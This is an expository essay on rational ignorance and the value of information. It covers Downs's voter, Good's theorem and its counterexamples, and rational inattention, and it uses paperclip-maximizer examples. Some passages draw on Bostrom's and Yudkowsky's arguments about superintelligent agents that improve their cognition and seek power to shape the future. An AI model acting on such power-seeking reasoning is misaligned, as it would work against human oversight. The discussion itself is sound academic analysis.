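# Rational ignorance and the value of information in goal-directed agents

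## Rational ignorance and the question it raises about AI

Rational ignorance means leaving a fact unlearned because its expected value to one's goals does not justify the time or effort of learning it. The term comes from the economics of politics, where economists use it to explain why voters might sensibly know little about candidates. The same reasoning applies to any agent with goals and limited time or effort, including an AI system. A very capable AI system could learn an enormous number of facts, but whether it would have reason to learn any particular one depends on its goals.

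The terms in this section come from decision theory, the study of how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and desires. A goal-directed agent is a person or machine that chooses actions according to how well it expects them to achieve its goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes artificial agents as, very roughly, AI systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. One example is a language model inside a larger program. A user states an objective, the model makes a plan, and the program carries out the plan and revises it as results come in.

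The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to bring an umbrella on a long walk. The walker wants to stay dry but would rather not carry anything. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the walker wants it: 10 for dry and unencumbered, 5 for dry but carrying the umbrella, and 0 for wet. A credence is the probability an agent assigns to a claim, and the walker's credence in rain is 0.6. The expected utility of an act is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whether or not it rains, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, so the walker should take the umbrella.

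The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the three outcomes had utilities of 8, 4 and 2, the walker would rank them as before, but leaving the umbrella behind would now have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The usual way to measure these sizes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, is to ask which gambles the agent would accept. On the original scale, a utility of 5 means that the walker is indifferent between carrying the umbrella and a fair coin toss between getting wet and staying dry with nothing to carry. This procedure doesn't restrict what the agent may want, so its preferences can be selfish, generous, sensible or strange.

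With the original utilities, taking the umbrella is the better choice for the walker whenever the credence in rain is above one half. A forecast that could only move the credence from 0.6 to 0.7 or 0.55 would not change the decision, so the walker would have no reason to spend even a minute looking it up. A forecast that might lower the credence to 0.2 could change the decision, so it may be worth looking up. Decision theorists call the expected improvement from deciding after an observation rather than before it the value of information, not counting the time, money or effort spent on the observation.

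### The voter who has no reason to study

Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, treated political information as something that takes a citizen's resources to acquire, mostly time. Even a free newspaper takes time to read. A rational person acquires another piece of information only if its expected return, meaning the improvement it brings to a decision, exceeds its expected cost. This cost is high in politics. Gibbons, in *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical*, lists some of what a well-informed voter would need to know: the parties' platforms, the likely effects of their policies, which officials are responsible for which results, and which problems a government can reasonably address.

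Unless one person's vote decides the election, the same party wins however that person votes. The voter therefore gains nothing by casting a "correct" vote instead of an "incorrect" one, and gets no return on the study needed to tell them apart. Downs concluded that it is irrational for most citizens to acquire political information for the purpose of voting.

A week before the 2008 US presidential election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin estimated the chance that a single vote would decide it (*What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, 2009). They multiplied the probability that a voter's state would be necessary for an electoral college victory by the probability that the state's vote would be tied in that case. The chance was highest in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, at about 1 in 10 million. The national average was 1 in 60 million.

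Suppose that a voter in Colorado stands to gain $10,000 if the better candidate wins, and that study would raise the voter's chance of picking that candidate by 0.2, say from 0.6 to 0.8. The study is then worth

1/10,000,000 × $10,000 × 0.2 = $0.0002,

or a fiftieth of a cent. Reading a single headline costs more than that.

Now keep the election and the study as they are and change only what the voter wants. This voter thinks the better candidate would bring a gain of $1,000 to each of 300 million people, and counts a stranger's dollar the same as a dollar of their own. The stake is $300 billion, and the study is worth

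1/10,000,000 × $300,000,000,000 × 0.2 = $6,000.

| Chance of deciding the election | Value of study: $10,000 at stake for the voter | Value of study: $1,000 at stake for each of 300 million people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 million | $0.0002 | $6,000 |
| 1 in 60 million | about $0.00003 | $1,000 |

If the study takes 40 hours and the voter values an hour at $30, it costs $1,200. The generous voter in Colorado should do it. A generous voter with average odds should skip it, or at least read less. The selfish voter should stay ignorant in either case. A Colorado voter who gives strangers a hundredth of the weight would value the study at about $60, enough to justify two hours of it. What it is rational to ignore therefore depends on the goal, even when the facts and the cost of learning them stay the same.

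Downs held that the return on a correct vote is infinitesimal under most circumstances, however much the voter would lose under the wrong party. This is about right when the loss falls on one person, but it fails for someone whose utility function adds up gains across a country, because the stake then grows with the population. Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, discusses a short proof by Toby Ord. Ord assumes that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak, and shows that in a single-level election whose result is not a foregone conclusion, one vote's chance of deciding it cannot be much lower than one divided by the number of voters. If the electorate doubles, that lower bound halves but twice as many people stand to gain, so the bound multiplied by the number of people who gain stays about the same.

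The condition about foregone conclusions matters a lot here. California has 15 to 20 million voters in a presidential election, and Gelman puts the chance of a tie there at far below 1 in 20 million, so even a very generous Californian may have little reason to study the candidates. The figure of 0.2 is also less certain than it looks, because the voter has to guess it before studying the candidates. Gibbons cites an argument by Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman that voting is rational only for a small group of people who are unusually well placed to judge.

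Downs allowed that a rational person might still become well informed. Some people do so because they expect a very close election. Others want to persuade fellow voters or lobby the government, so political knowledge has instrumental value for them, meaning it is valuable because it helps them achieve something else. Some enjoy being informed and give the knowledge final value, or value for its own sake. The tiny odds of deciding an election do not affect their reason for reading the news. Everyone also picks up some information without trying, from the car radio or the newspaper at the barber's.

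A rationally ignorant voter will usually know something, and small amounts of knowledge can matter. *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (Martinelli, 2003) models an election in which each voter chooses how accurate a signal to acquire about which of two alternatives is better. As the electorate grows, each voter acquires less accuracy, as Downs would expect. If even the first bit of accuracy has a positive marginal cost, voters in a large enough electorate acquire none, and the outcome is no better than a coin toss. If the marginal cost starts at zero, every voter acquires a little, and many votes that are each slightly better than chance can add up to a good decision. In one of Martinelli's examples, where the cost rises with the square of the accuracy, the better alternative wins about 74% of the time, however large the electorate becomes. When the cost rises with the cube,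 that probability approaches one as the electorate grows.

All of this concerns what would serve a voter's goals, but real voters may not reason this way. In *Ignorance, Yes. Rational, No* (Cato Unbound, 2013), Jeffrey Friedman objected that most of them have never considered the odds.

### Information as a means for machines

Bostrom (2012) reached a similar view of knowledge in *The Superintelligent Will* by asking what one could predict about a superintelligent agent, meaning one whose reasoning far exceeds any human's, without knowing its final goals. Part of his answer was that some things are useful for almost any goal. An agent that reasons better makes better decisions and is more likely to get what it wants, so many kinds of agent have an instrumental reason to improve their own thinking. For similar reasons, he wrote, agents will tend to value many kinds of information.

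Bostrom spends most of the passage explaining why he says "many kinds" rather than "all kinds". An agent that does not value knowledge for its own sake has no general reason to seek knowledge that is useless to it. Nor does it have a general reason to fix every flaw in its reasoning. If an agent's credences break the rules of probability, a clever bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that each look favorable but together guarantee a loss. But an agent that never bets, or does not expect to meet such a bookmaker, loses little by leaving some of its credences inconsistent, and it saves the effort of repairing them.

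His next example is an agent that can call on reliable expert advice. It may need little knowledge of its own, and if knowledge takes time to acquire or space to store, it may prefer to have less. Voters do something similar when they follow a party or a trusted commentator. Gibbons points out that some of these shortcuts mislead, and that working out which ones are reliable is slow and demanding. An agent that relies on experts has the same problem. It has less to learn, but it still has to learn which advisers to trust, and that may be hard.

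Bostrom describes the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock and then attaches itself there permanently. It then has few decisions left to make and less need for complex information processing, so it can do without part of its brain, which it digests. A modest goal does not similarly reduce an agent's need for information. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can repeatedly check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if checking uses up nothing the agent cares about, it has no reason to stop.

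At the other extreme is an agent with nearly unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence, which would give it the power to shape the future as it prefers. Bostrom expects such an agent to place a very high instrumental value on improving its own cognition. He offers no method for working out which facts are worth having for agents between this one and the sea squirt. He says that the usefulness of a cognitive ability depends on the agent's final goals and its situation, and the voter example supports the claim about goals.

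The *orthogonality thesis*, in the form Bostrom gave it, is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, though some philosophers dispute this usage. If he is right, we cannot infer from a system's intelligence that it wants to know things for their own sake.

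A system without curiosity might still do a great deal of science. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* considers a hypothetical AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Yudkowsky argues that this AI would study electromagnetism because doing so would help it make paperclips. He is responding to the objection that it would ignore such subjects and fall behind more curious rivals. Anyone who raises this objection has already seen that electromagnetism would help, and an AI that plans at least as well as the critic would see it too. The argument depends on the AI being able to tell, before it investigates, which investigations are likely to help.

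An agent tracks a fact when it has an internal state that reliably changes with the fact and guides what the agent does. The paperclip maker would track many facts about physics, but presumably not facts that had no bearing on paperclips. This raises the questions of which facts a capable AI would track and whether tracking them would be a way of caring about facts.

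## The value of information, and when free information is worth having

To calculate the value of information, take each result e that an observation might have and find the best expected utility open to the agent after that result. Average these figures, weighting each by the agent's credence P(e) that the result will occur. Then subtract the best expected utility open to the agent without the observation:

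value of an observation = Σ P(e) × (best expected utility given e) − (best expected utility without it)

The sum runs over every possible result, and the answer is the most that the agent should be willing to pay for the observation.

Suppose a paperclip maker can mine only one of two sites, and its utility is the number of clips it makes. Site A will certainly yield enough iron for 100 clips. Site B will yield enough for 200 clips if its ore is rich and 20 if it is poor, and the maker's credence that the ore is rich is 0.4. Site B's expected yield is 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 20 = 92 clips. Without more information, the maker should choose site A.

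If a drill core showed for certain whether the ore is rich or poor, the maker would go to B if it is rich and to A if it is poor. Before seeing the core, the maker can expect 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 100 = 140 clips, which is 40 more than it could expect without the core. These 40 clips are the value of perfect information about the ore, the most that any study of the ore could be worth.

If a survey replaces the core and gives the right result 80% of the time, whether the ore is rich or poor, it will come back "rich" with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. Rich ore accounts for 0.32 of that 0.44, so a "rich" result should raise the maker's credence that the ore is rich from 0.4 to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73. A "poor" result should lower it to 0.08/0.56, or about 0.14. Decision theorists call this revision conditionalization. The agent's new credence in a claim is its old credence in that claim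 given what the agent has learned.

| Expected clips | Survey result "rich" (probability 0.44) | Survey result "poor" (probability 0.56) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Site B | 150.9 | 45.7 | 92 |
| Better site after each result | 150.9 | 100 | 122.4 |

The survey is worth 122.4 − 100 = 22.4 clips, a little over half as much as the drill core.

Site B is the better choice only when the maker's credence in rich ore is above 4/9, or about 0.44. As with the walker's weather forecast, an observation that cannot move the credence across that threshold is worth nothing. If the maker started with a credence of 0.4, a survey that was right only 54% of the time would be useless, because site A would still be the better choice after a "rich" result. If the maker started at 0.01, perfect information would be worth just 1 clip, and the 80% survey would be worth nothing,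 because a "rich" result would raise the credence only to about 0.04. The value of information also depends on the stakes. If rich ore at site B meant 5,000 clips instead of 200, perfect information would be worth 49 clips at the same credence.

Even a fact about paperclips can be worthless to the paperclip maker. Suppose it thinks poor ore at site B is equally likely to yield 10 clips or 30. Learning which is true would change B's expected yield to 86 or 98. Both are below site A's 100, so the maker would choose A either way.

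### Facts that are useful only together

Suppose the maker also has a machine with two hidden switches. Each is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other. The green button produces 100 clips if the switches match, and the red button produces 100 if they differ. The wrong button produces nothing, and the maker can press only once.

Without looking, the maker can expect 50 clips. If it looks only at the left switch and finds it up, the right switch is still equally likely to be up or down, so the maker can still expect only 50. The same is true if it looks only at the right switch. Looking at both guarantees 100 clips, so the two facts together are worth 50 clips, even though neither is worth anything alone.

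An agent that valued each look separately would not give up even one clip to see either switch. If each look used up 10 clips, it would miss a net gain of 30 clips. It can avoid this by evaluating whole plans, such as "look at both switches, then press", but the number of plans grows quickly, since twenty facts have more than a million possible combinations.

Facts can also overlap, making them worth less together than the sum of their separate values. A second 80% survey of site B, with errors independent of the first, would be worth 22.4 clips on its own. Added to the first survey, it is worth only about 1.3 clips, because the maker would mine B only if both surveys came back "rich".

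A fact is therefore goal-relevant if, alone or together with other facts, it could change which action best serves the agent's goal. Each switch is goal-relevant even though observing it alone has no value.

### Why free information does not lower expected utility

In all these examples, the value of an observation is zero or more. Under some assumptions, this holds for any observation and any set of actions. The proof takes three steps.

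1. Pick the action that looks best now. Its expected utility now is the average of its expected utilities after each possible result, weighted by the probabilities of those results.
2. That action will still be available after any result. The best action at that point must therefore have an expected utility at least as high.
3. Average over the results. Choosing the best action after each result gives an average at least as high as sticking with the original action, and by step 1 the original action's average is its expected utility now.

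In the table above, site A looks best now, with an average of 100. The maker can do better on average only because it would switch to site B after a "rich" result. If the same site were best after every result, the two averages would be equal.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the agent to a government that wants the highest total income and has to choose one tax system for the whole United States. If the government could instead give each state whichever available system gives that state the highest income, no state would have a lower income than under the single system, so the national total could not fall. The states correspond to possible results, and the tax systems correspond to actions.

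The proof is about expected results, so an agent can still be unlucky. There is a 12% chance that the ore at site B is poor and the survey comes back "rich". The maker would then get 20 clips when it could have had 100.

Philosophers call this result Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good, although others had proved versions of it before him. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces it to a puzzle about probability. A horse might have one probability of winning given only that a champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything a bettor knows about the race. The puzzle is why the bettor should prefer the probability based on more evidence, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. John Maynard Keynes discussed a version of this question in 1921 and found it "highly perplexing".

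The earliest proof in Torsell's account comes from two manuscript pages that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, published long after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey 1990). Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, explains Ramsey's reasoning with a graph of the best available expected utility against the agent's credence. For the paperclip maker, the graph is flat at 100 clips up to a credence of 4/9, then climbs in a straight line to 200. The survey will move the maker's credence from 0.4 to either 0.14 or 0.73. A straight line between the points on the graph at those two credences has a height of 122.4 at 0.4, which is 22.4 above the graph. That gap is the expected gain from the survey. The graph only bends upward, so a line joining two of its points never passes below it, and the expected gain is never negative.

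Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who spent the academic year 1929–30 in Cambridge, published a related argument in 1931. She compared two people who bet on the same series of cases, one of whom knows more about each case. Torsell illustrates the argument with a bag of coins in which red coins land heads 80% of the time and blue coins 30%. Suppose 40 of 100 coins are red and each correct call wins $1. A bettor who cannot see the colors can expect $50. A bettor who can see them calls heads on red and tails on blue, and can expect 0.8 × 40 + 0.7 × 60 = $74. Hosiasson first assumed that outcomes would occur exactly as often as their probabilities implied, so the informed bettor would actually win at least as much as the other. She then dropped that assumption and compared only expected winnings, which brought her close to the modern theorem.

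Leonard Savage proved the result independently in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Good published his proof in a three-page note in 1967, replying to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should make new observations. Good thought the theorem also explained why agents should use the evidence they already have, since consulting one's own records is a kind of observation. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, think he conflated two principles, one about seeking new evidence and one about using all the evidence one already has.

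### When looking changes the situation

The proof assumes that the agent has the same actions available, with the same consequences, whether it chooses now or later. Skyrms illustrates how this assumption can fail with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry until they need it. When they do, Abbott asks whether he is sure it is dry, and Costello replies that he lit it a little while ago to check, which means they can no longer use it.

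Other people's reactions can have the same effect. Suppose a rival will see the survey team leave for site B and will claim site A before the team returns. After the survey the maker can mine only B, where it expects 92 clips. That is 8 fewer than it could have expected without the survey, even if the surveyors work for nothing. Good's defenders don't count such a survey as free, because it takes away one of the maker's options. By their definition, neither case is a counterexample.

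Free information can leave an agent worse off in expectation when someone has predicted the agent's choice, even if looking removes no option and lowers no payoff. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, an online essay, describes a psychologist who has worked out which of two boxes a person would take without any evidence favoring either, and has put $1 in that box. A bystander who saw her do it offers the person a note naming the box, and the person is 90% confident that the note is right. If the person ignores the note, they can expect the full dollar, but if they read it, they will take the box it names and can expect only 90 cents. The essay traces the theorem's failure to its proof, which assumes that choosing now is worth only as much as the best single box. Each box taken separately has an expected value of 50 cents, but whichever one the person picks unaided will contain the dollar.

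One possible answer is for the person to notice which box they are inclined to take before reading the note. Their inclination is better evidence than the note, so after noticing it they can safely read the note and ignore it. This works only for agents that can observe their own inclinations in time.

Skyrms discusses another case with a predictor, based on Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with a clear box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. She offers the agent a peek inside the closed box, and warns that her predictions are just as reliable for people who peek. An agent that follows evidential decision theory judges an action by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that it takes that action. Without looking, it would take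 only the closed box. But it knows that after looking, it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and that people who take both usually find the closed box empty, so it refuses to peek.

Skyrms blames evidential decision theory. He argues that the theorem holds under causal decision theory, in which an agent judges an action by what it would cause. The case of the psychologist and the note casts doubt on this, because the agent in it follows causal decision theory. Such cases are rare in ordinary life, where few people can predict a choice so accurately, but they show that maximizing expected utility is not enough for the theorem to hold.

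### Agents that cannot fully trust themselves

The proof also assumes that the agent is certain it will conditionalize on whatever it learns and then choose the best action. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that a rational agent should not be certain of this. People often forget how rare something is when they see evidence for it, and any physical agent, including an AI system, can malfunction.

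The 80% survey is worth nothing to the maker whose credence in rich ore is only 0.01, since it should mine site A whatever the result. But the maker might think there is a 10% chance that it will forget how rare rich ore is and treat a "rich" result as 80% likely to be true. That mistake would send it to site B, where it should expect 27 clips instead of 100. A "rich" result has a probability of about 0.21, so the free survey has an expected value of about −1.5 clips. The maker should then refuse the survey, even if it would in fact have reasoned correctly.

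Doubts like these can be a good reason to decline information that would otherwise be useful. In one of Neth's examples, a woman named Ann can watch one flip of a coin of unknown bias before betting on the next. The flip should lead her to make a modest bet with an expected profit, but she fears it will make her overconfident and lead her to make a reckless bet that could win $2 or lose $10. If she thinks the probability of overconfidence is more than 1/7, she should not watch. Neth suggests that similar doubts may explain why some people decline medical tests or avoid checking their investments every day.

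Ann could avoid the problem by asking a friend to watch the flip and place the modest bet for her. More generally, an agent that distrusts its future judgment can sometimes decide in advance what to do after each result and have someone or something more reliable carry out the plan.

Skyrms shows that the theorem only needs the agent to trust its own future credences, even if the information doesn't come from something like a survey with a list of possible results. For example, if the agent supposes that it will later have a credence of 0.7 in rain, then on that supposition its credence in rain should be 0.7 now. Ulysses did not trust his future credences in this way. He expected the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were safe, but he did not take this as a sign that they were.

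Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger failure, in which an agent updates and chooses perfectly but cannot always tell what it has learned. Ye gives a small version of their case in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*. An unmarked clock has a single hand that points in one of four directions, numbered 1 to 4, and the agent thinks each equally likely. When the agent glances at the clock from a distance, it can rule out only the direction opposite the hand. If the hand points at 2, the agent learns that the hand points at 1, 2 or 3.

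The agent can buy a bet that costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the number is odd, or a similar bet on even. Before looking, it would buy neither, since each has an expected loss of 10 cents. Suppose it looks while the hand is at 2. Two of the three remaining numbers are odd, so its credence in odd rises to 2/3. It buys the bet on odd and loses. Wherever the hand is pointing, the agent buys the losing bet. It can work this out beforehand, so it should not look.

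Ahmed and Salow argue that a blurry glance does not tell the agent exactly what its evidence is. If the agent knew that its evidence was "1, 2 or 3", it could infer that the hand is at 2, since it gets that evidence only when the hand is there. But for all it knows, the hand is at 3 and its evidence is "2, 3 or 4". These two possible results overlap, whereas the proof averages over results of which only one can be true.

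Critics can reply that agents always know what their evidence is, or that a real glance would leave the agent most confident in the true direction. Ahmed and Salow accept that looking would be worthwhile if it left a credence of 0.8 in the true direction and 0.1 in each neighboring one. With suitably priced bets, looking stops being worthwhile only when the agent's credence in each neighboring direction is above 1/4. They do not claim that human vision works like that, but they argue that if the value of free information depends on how perception works, the principle that free information is worth having is not the truism it seems to be.

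### Imprecise beliefs and caution about risk

Some philosophers think that an agent with very little evidence should have a set of probabilities, all of which fit what it knows, instead of a single credence. Bradley and Steele show how this can lead the agent to pay to avoid evidence.

In their example, 10 black and 10 white marbles fill two urns, X and Y, with 10 marbles in each. The agent has no idea how the colors are divided. Someone will flip a fair coin to choose an urn, then draw one marble from it. The agent can accept a bet that gains 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Half of the 20 marbles are black, so the probability of black is exactly 0.5 and the bet has an expected utility of 1.

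Now suppose that before deciding, the agent can learn which urn the marble will come from. If it learns that the urn is X, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, because X could contain any proportion of black marbles. The expected utility of the bet could then be anywhere from −1 to 3. The same is true if the urn is Y. Learning which urn it is makes the agent's beliefs about the marble's color less definite, which philosophers call dilation.

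Under one decision rule, the agent judges each option by its lowest expected utility across the agent's set of probabilities. It would accept the bet before learning which urn it is, but decline it afterward and end up with 0. If it foresees this, it would pay any amount less than 1 to avoid learning which urn it is.

Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, under which an agent rejects an option only if some other option is better according to every probability in its set. They prove that this rule never requires an agent to avoid free evidence, though it sometimes permits the agent to do so. They think no plausible rule for imprecise beliefs can do better. Someone who thinks that paying for ignorance is plainly irrational could instead take the example as a reason for agents to have precise credences.

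A similar problem arises for agents that have precise credences but are especially cautious about risk. Under the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, an agent can give bad outcomes more weight than expected utility theory allows. As Ye describes it, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If this function squares the probability, site B is worth only 20 + 180 × 0.4² = 48.8 to a paperclip maker of this kind, while site A is still worth 100.

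Offer this maker the free 80% survey. After a "rich" result, its credence in rich ore would be about 0.727, and site B would be worth 20 + 180 × 0.727², or about 115. It would therefore mine site B. Before the survey, though, the maker can see where this would lead: 20 clips with probability 0.12, 100 with probability 0.56, and 200 with probability 0.32. By its own standard, that gamble is worth

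20 + 80 × 0.88² + 100 × 0.32² ≈ 92.

The agent would rather have 100 clips for certain, so it refuses the survey. It would still accept the drill core, which cannot mislead it and is worth 16 clips by the same standard.

The risk-weighted theory violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which says that if two options have the same outcome in some situation, that outcome should not affect which option an agent prefers. The theory can lead an agent to refuse free information. Some decision theorists think this is a good reason to keep the axiom, and Neth reports that Buchak herself considers it a serious drawback of her theory. Ahmed and Salow are less sure that it settles the matter. Evidence can be misleading, and an agent that cares more about the risk of being misled may reasonably judge that a little evidence isn't worth having.

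Ye offers a way for cautious agents to accept the evidence. A survey gives the maker new plans, such as "mine B if the result is rich", and the maker can still plan to mine A whatever the result. If the maker can choose the plan that looks best beforehand and stick to it, it can accept the survey, ignore the result and lose nothing. The same policy would protect the agent looking at the clock. But after a "rich" result the maker would have to mine site A while preferring site B, and many decision theorists doubt that it is rational to follow a plan one no longer prefers.

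### Wanting not to know

An agent's goals can also include ignorance. Bradley and Steele imagine someone deciding between reading *Murder on the Orient Express* and going for a walk. A friend offers to reveal the murderer first. The would-be reader cares about whether they know the murderer's identity, rather than who it is. Since the answer would spoil the book, they have a good reason to refuse it even though it is free.

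Bradley and Steele reply that this information is not free in the sense the theorem requires. Reading the novel in suspense and reading it knowing the answer are different outcomes, with different utilities for the reader. This seems right, but it makes the theorem less general than it first appears, because whether information is free now depends on what the agent wants. An agent that cares only about the number of paperclips, for example, has no such reason to prefer ignorance. The theorem also assumes that learning will not change the agent's goals.

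### Looking as one more action

One can hold that an agent should seek information only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, without holding that free information is always worth having. Looking is an action, so an agent can compare it with not looking, just as it compares site A with site B. The comparison should include all the consequences the agent expects from looking, such as a rival's response, its own possible mistakes or a spoiled novel. If looking comes out worse, the agent should not look, even if the information is free. The formula at the start of this section is sufficient only when looking has no such side effects and the agent trusts itself to use the result well. If the agent has imprecise beliefs, the comparison may give no definite answer, and then the agent may either look or not.

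Ahmed and Salow also defend a principle close to Good's theorem that holds for both the clock and the cautious agent. They argue that a rational agent will make its action depend on the answer to a question whenever it can freely do so. The agent chooses in advance how its action will depend on the answer, and one of its options is to do the same thing whatever the answer is. The extra options therefore cannot leave it worse off by its own standards.

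This principle does not require the agent to learn anything. Suppose the maker can program a drilling rig to test the ore at site B, mine there if it is rich and move to site A if it is poor. The maker can then expect 140 clips, the same as with the drill core, without learning whether the ore at site B is rich.

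## Costs of learning, and judging a fact before it is known

Good's theorem applies to free information, and very little information is free. When the paperclip maker surveys site B, the drills use up iron and production waits until the surveyors return. Interpreting their measurements takes computation, keeping the results takes storage, and whoever supervises the survey has less attention for everything else. To weigh these losses against the survey's value, the maker has to express them all in clips.

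The largest cost of learning is often what the agent could have done instead. Clemson University's *The Theory of Rational Ignorance* gives the example of a heart surgeon whose time is worth $500 an hour. If she spends an hour comparing grocery advertisements to save $10, she ends up $490 worse off, even if the newspapers are free.

The basic rule is to keep making observations until the next one's expected value no longer exceeds its cost. Suppose each 80% survey costs 2 clips. The first is worth 22.4 clips, so the maker should commission it. If the result is "rich", a second survey is worth about 2.9 clips, because the maker would switch back to site A after a "poor" result. The maker should therefore commission the second survey too. If the two results conflict, the credence returns to 0.4 and a third survey is worth 22.4 clips again. The maker therefore cannot fix the best number of surveys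 in advance.

The rule can also make an agent stop too soon. If the first survey comes back "poor", the maker's credence falls to 1/7. The next survey is worth nothing by itself, since even a "rich" result would only bring the credence back to 0.4, where the maker would still choose site A. But a "rich" result has a 2/7 chance and would make another survey worth 22.4 clips. The plan "survey again, and once more if the result is rich" is therefore worth 2/7 × 22.4 = 6.4 clips and costs about 2.6 clips on average. As with the two switches, the maker has to evaluate the whole plan. It should stop only when no plan for further observation is worth its expected cost.

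### When a little information is worth nothing

Suppose the maker can choose how accurate its survey will be, and each percentage point above 50% costs half a clip.

| Accuracy of survey | Value in clips | Cost in clips | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 54% | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 60% | 4.8 | 5 | −0.2 |
| 80% | 22.4 | 15 | 7.4 |
| 100% | 40 | 25 | 15 |

A survey is worthless to the maker unless it is more than about 54.5% accurate, because a less accurate one can't change the maker's choice. Above that, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.88 clips. A maker that started with no survey and considered only whether one more point would gain more clips than it used would never start surveying, even though a perfect survey would bring a net gain of 15 clips.

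The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that this pattern also occurs in other kinds of choices. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* explains that, in their model, the marginal value of a small amount of information is zero. Free information is never harmful in such a model, so any useful information must bring increasing returns over some range.

The first small amount of information is also worth almost nothing when an agent can adjust its action smoothly. Suppose the maker sets a furnace temperature and loses a number of clips equal to the square of its error in degrees. A reading that moves its best estimate by 10 degrees in either direction saves 100 clips on average, while one that moves it by 1 degree saves only 1 clip, because the saving grows with the square of the movement.

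The result has exceptions. If the maker's credence in rich ore were exactly 4/9, it would be indifferent between the sites, and even a 51% survey would be worth about 0.9 clips. Radner and Stiglitz also assumed finite numbers of possible states and results. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, point out that this excludes most analyses of how much information to acquire, and they give conditions under which the result holds more generally. De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, found a sufficient condition that depends only on the information, not on the agent's preferences. When that condition fails, the first small amount of information is valuable for some set of payoffs.

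Whitmeyer (2024) emphasizes in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that the answer also depends on how one measures an amount of information. If it is measured by the chance of seeing the drill core, a 1% chance is worth 0.4 clips to the maker and a 2% chance is worth 0.8, so even a small amount of information has value. In practice, though, a first look is more often a crude survey than a small chance at a perfect one. An agent should not conclude that a subject is worthless to it just because a brief look would be.

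### Choosing how closely to look

Rational inattention means choosing how precisely to observe something when greater precision takes more resources. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modeled people whose actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity, so they have to choose which information to send through it. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, describe the freedom to choose any kind of signal as the distinctive feature of this approach. Older models usually let the agent choose from only a few kinds.

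Many later models replace the fixed limit with a penalty for using information. In Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, the agent maximizes its expected utility minus λ times the information it uses. Information here means the expected reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An agent with credences p₁, p₂ and so on in the possible states has an entropy of −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Learning how a fair coin landed removes ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, and λ is the utility subtracted for each nat. Matějka and McKay defend this measure by pointing out that it is proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions the agent should expect to ask.

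Suppose there are two equally likely states, and the agent gets a payoff of 1 if its action matches the state and 0 if it does not. If it looks closely enough to be right with probability p, its expected utility minus the cost of the information is

p − λ[ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

A small increase in p raises the expected payoff by the same amount, and raises the cost by λ ln(p/(1 − p)) times that amount. The agent should keep looking until the extra cost equals the extra payoff, which happens when ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1/λ. Solving for p gives

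p = e^(1/λ) / (1 + e^(1/λ)).

| Price of a nat (λ) | Chance of a correct choice | Information used, in nats | Expected payoff minus cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.56 |

Guessing costs nothing and has an expected payoff of 0.5. At every price in the table, the agent does better by looking, but it always stops before it is certain, because the marginal cost of accuracy grows without limit as the agent approaches certainty. Raising the stakes has the same effect on accuracy as lowering the price. An agent that faces a price of 2 but stands to gain 10 would be right 99% of the time.

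Here the agent starts indifferent, so even a little information is worth gathering. If it already leans strongly toward one state, it may gather none. At a price of 0.5, an agent that gathers information will stop when its credence in one state reaches 0.88, so an agent that starts with a credence of 0.9 shouldn't gather any. In this sense, rational ignorance is an extreme case of rational inattention.

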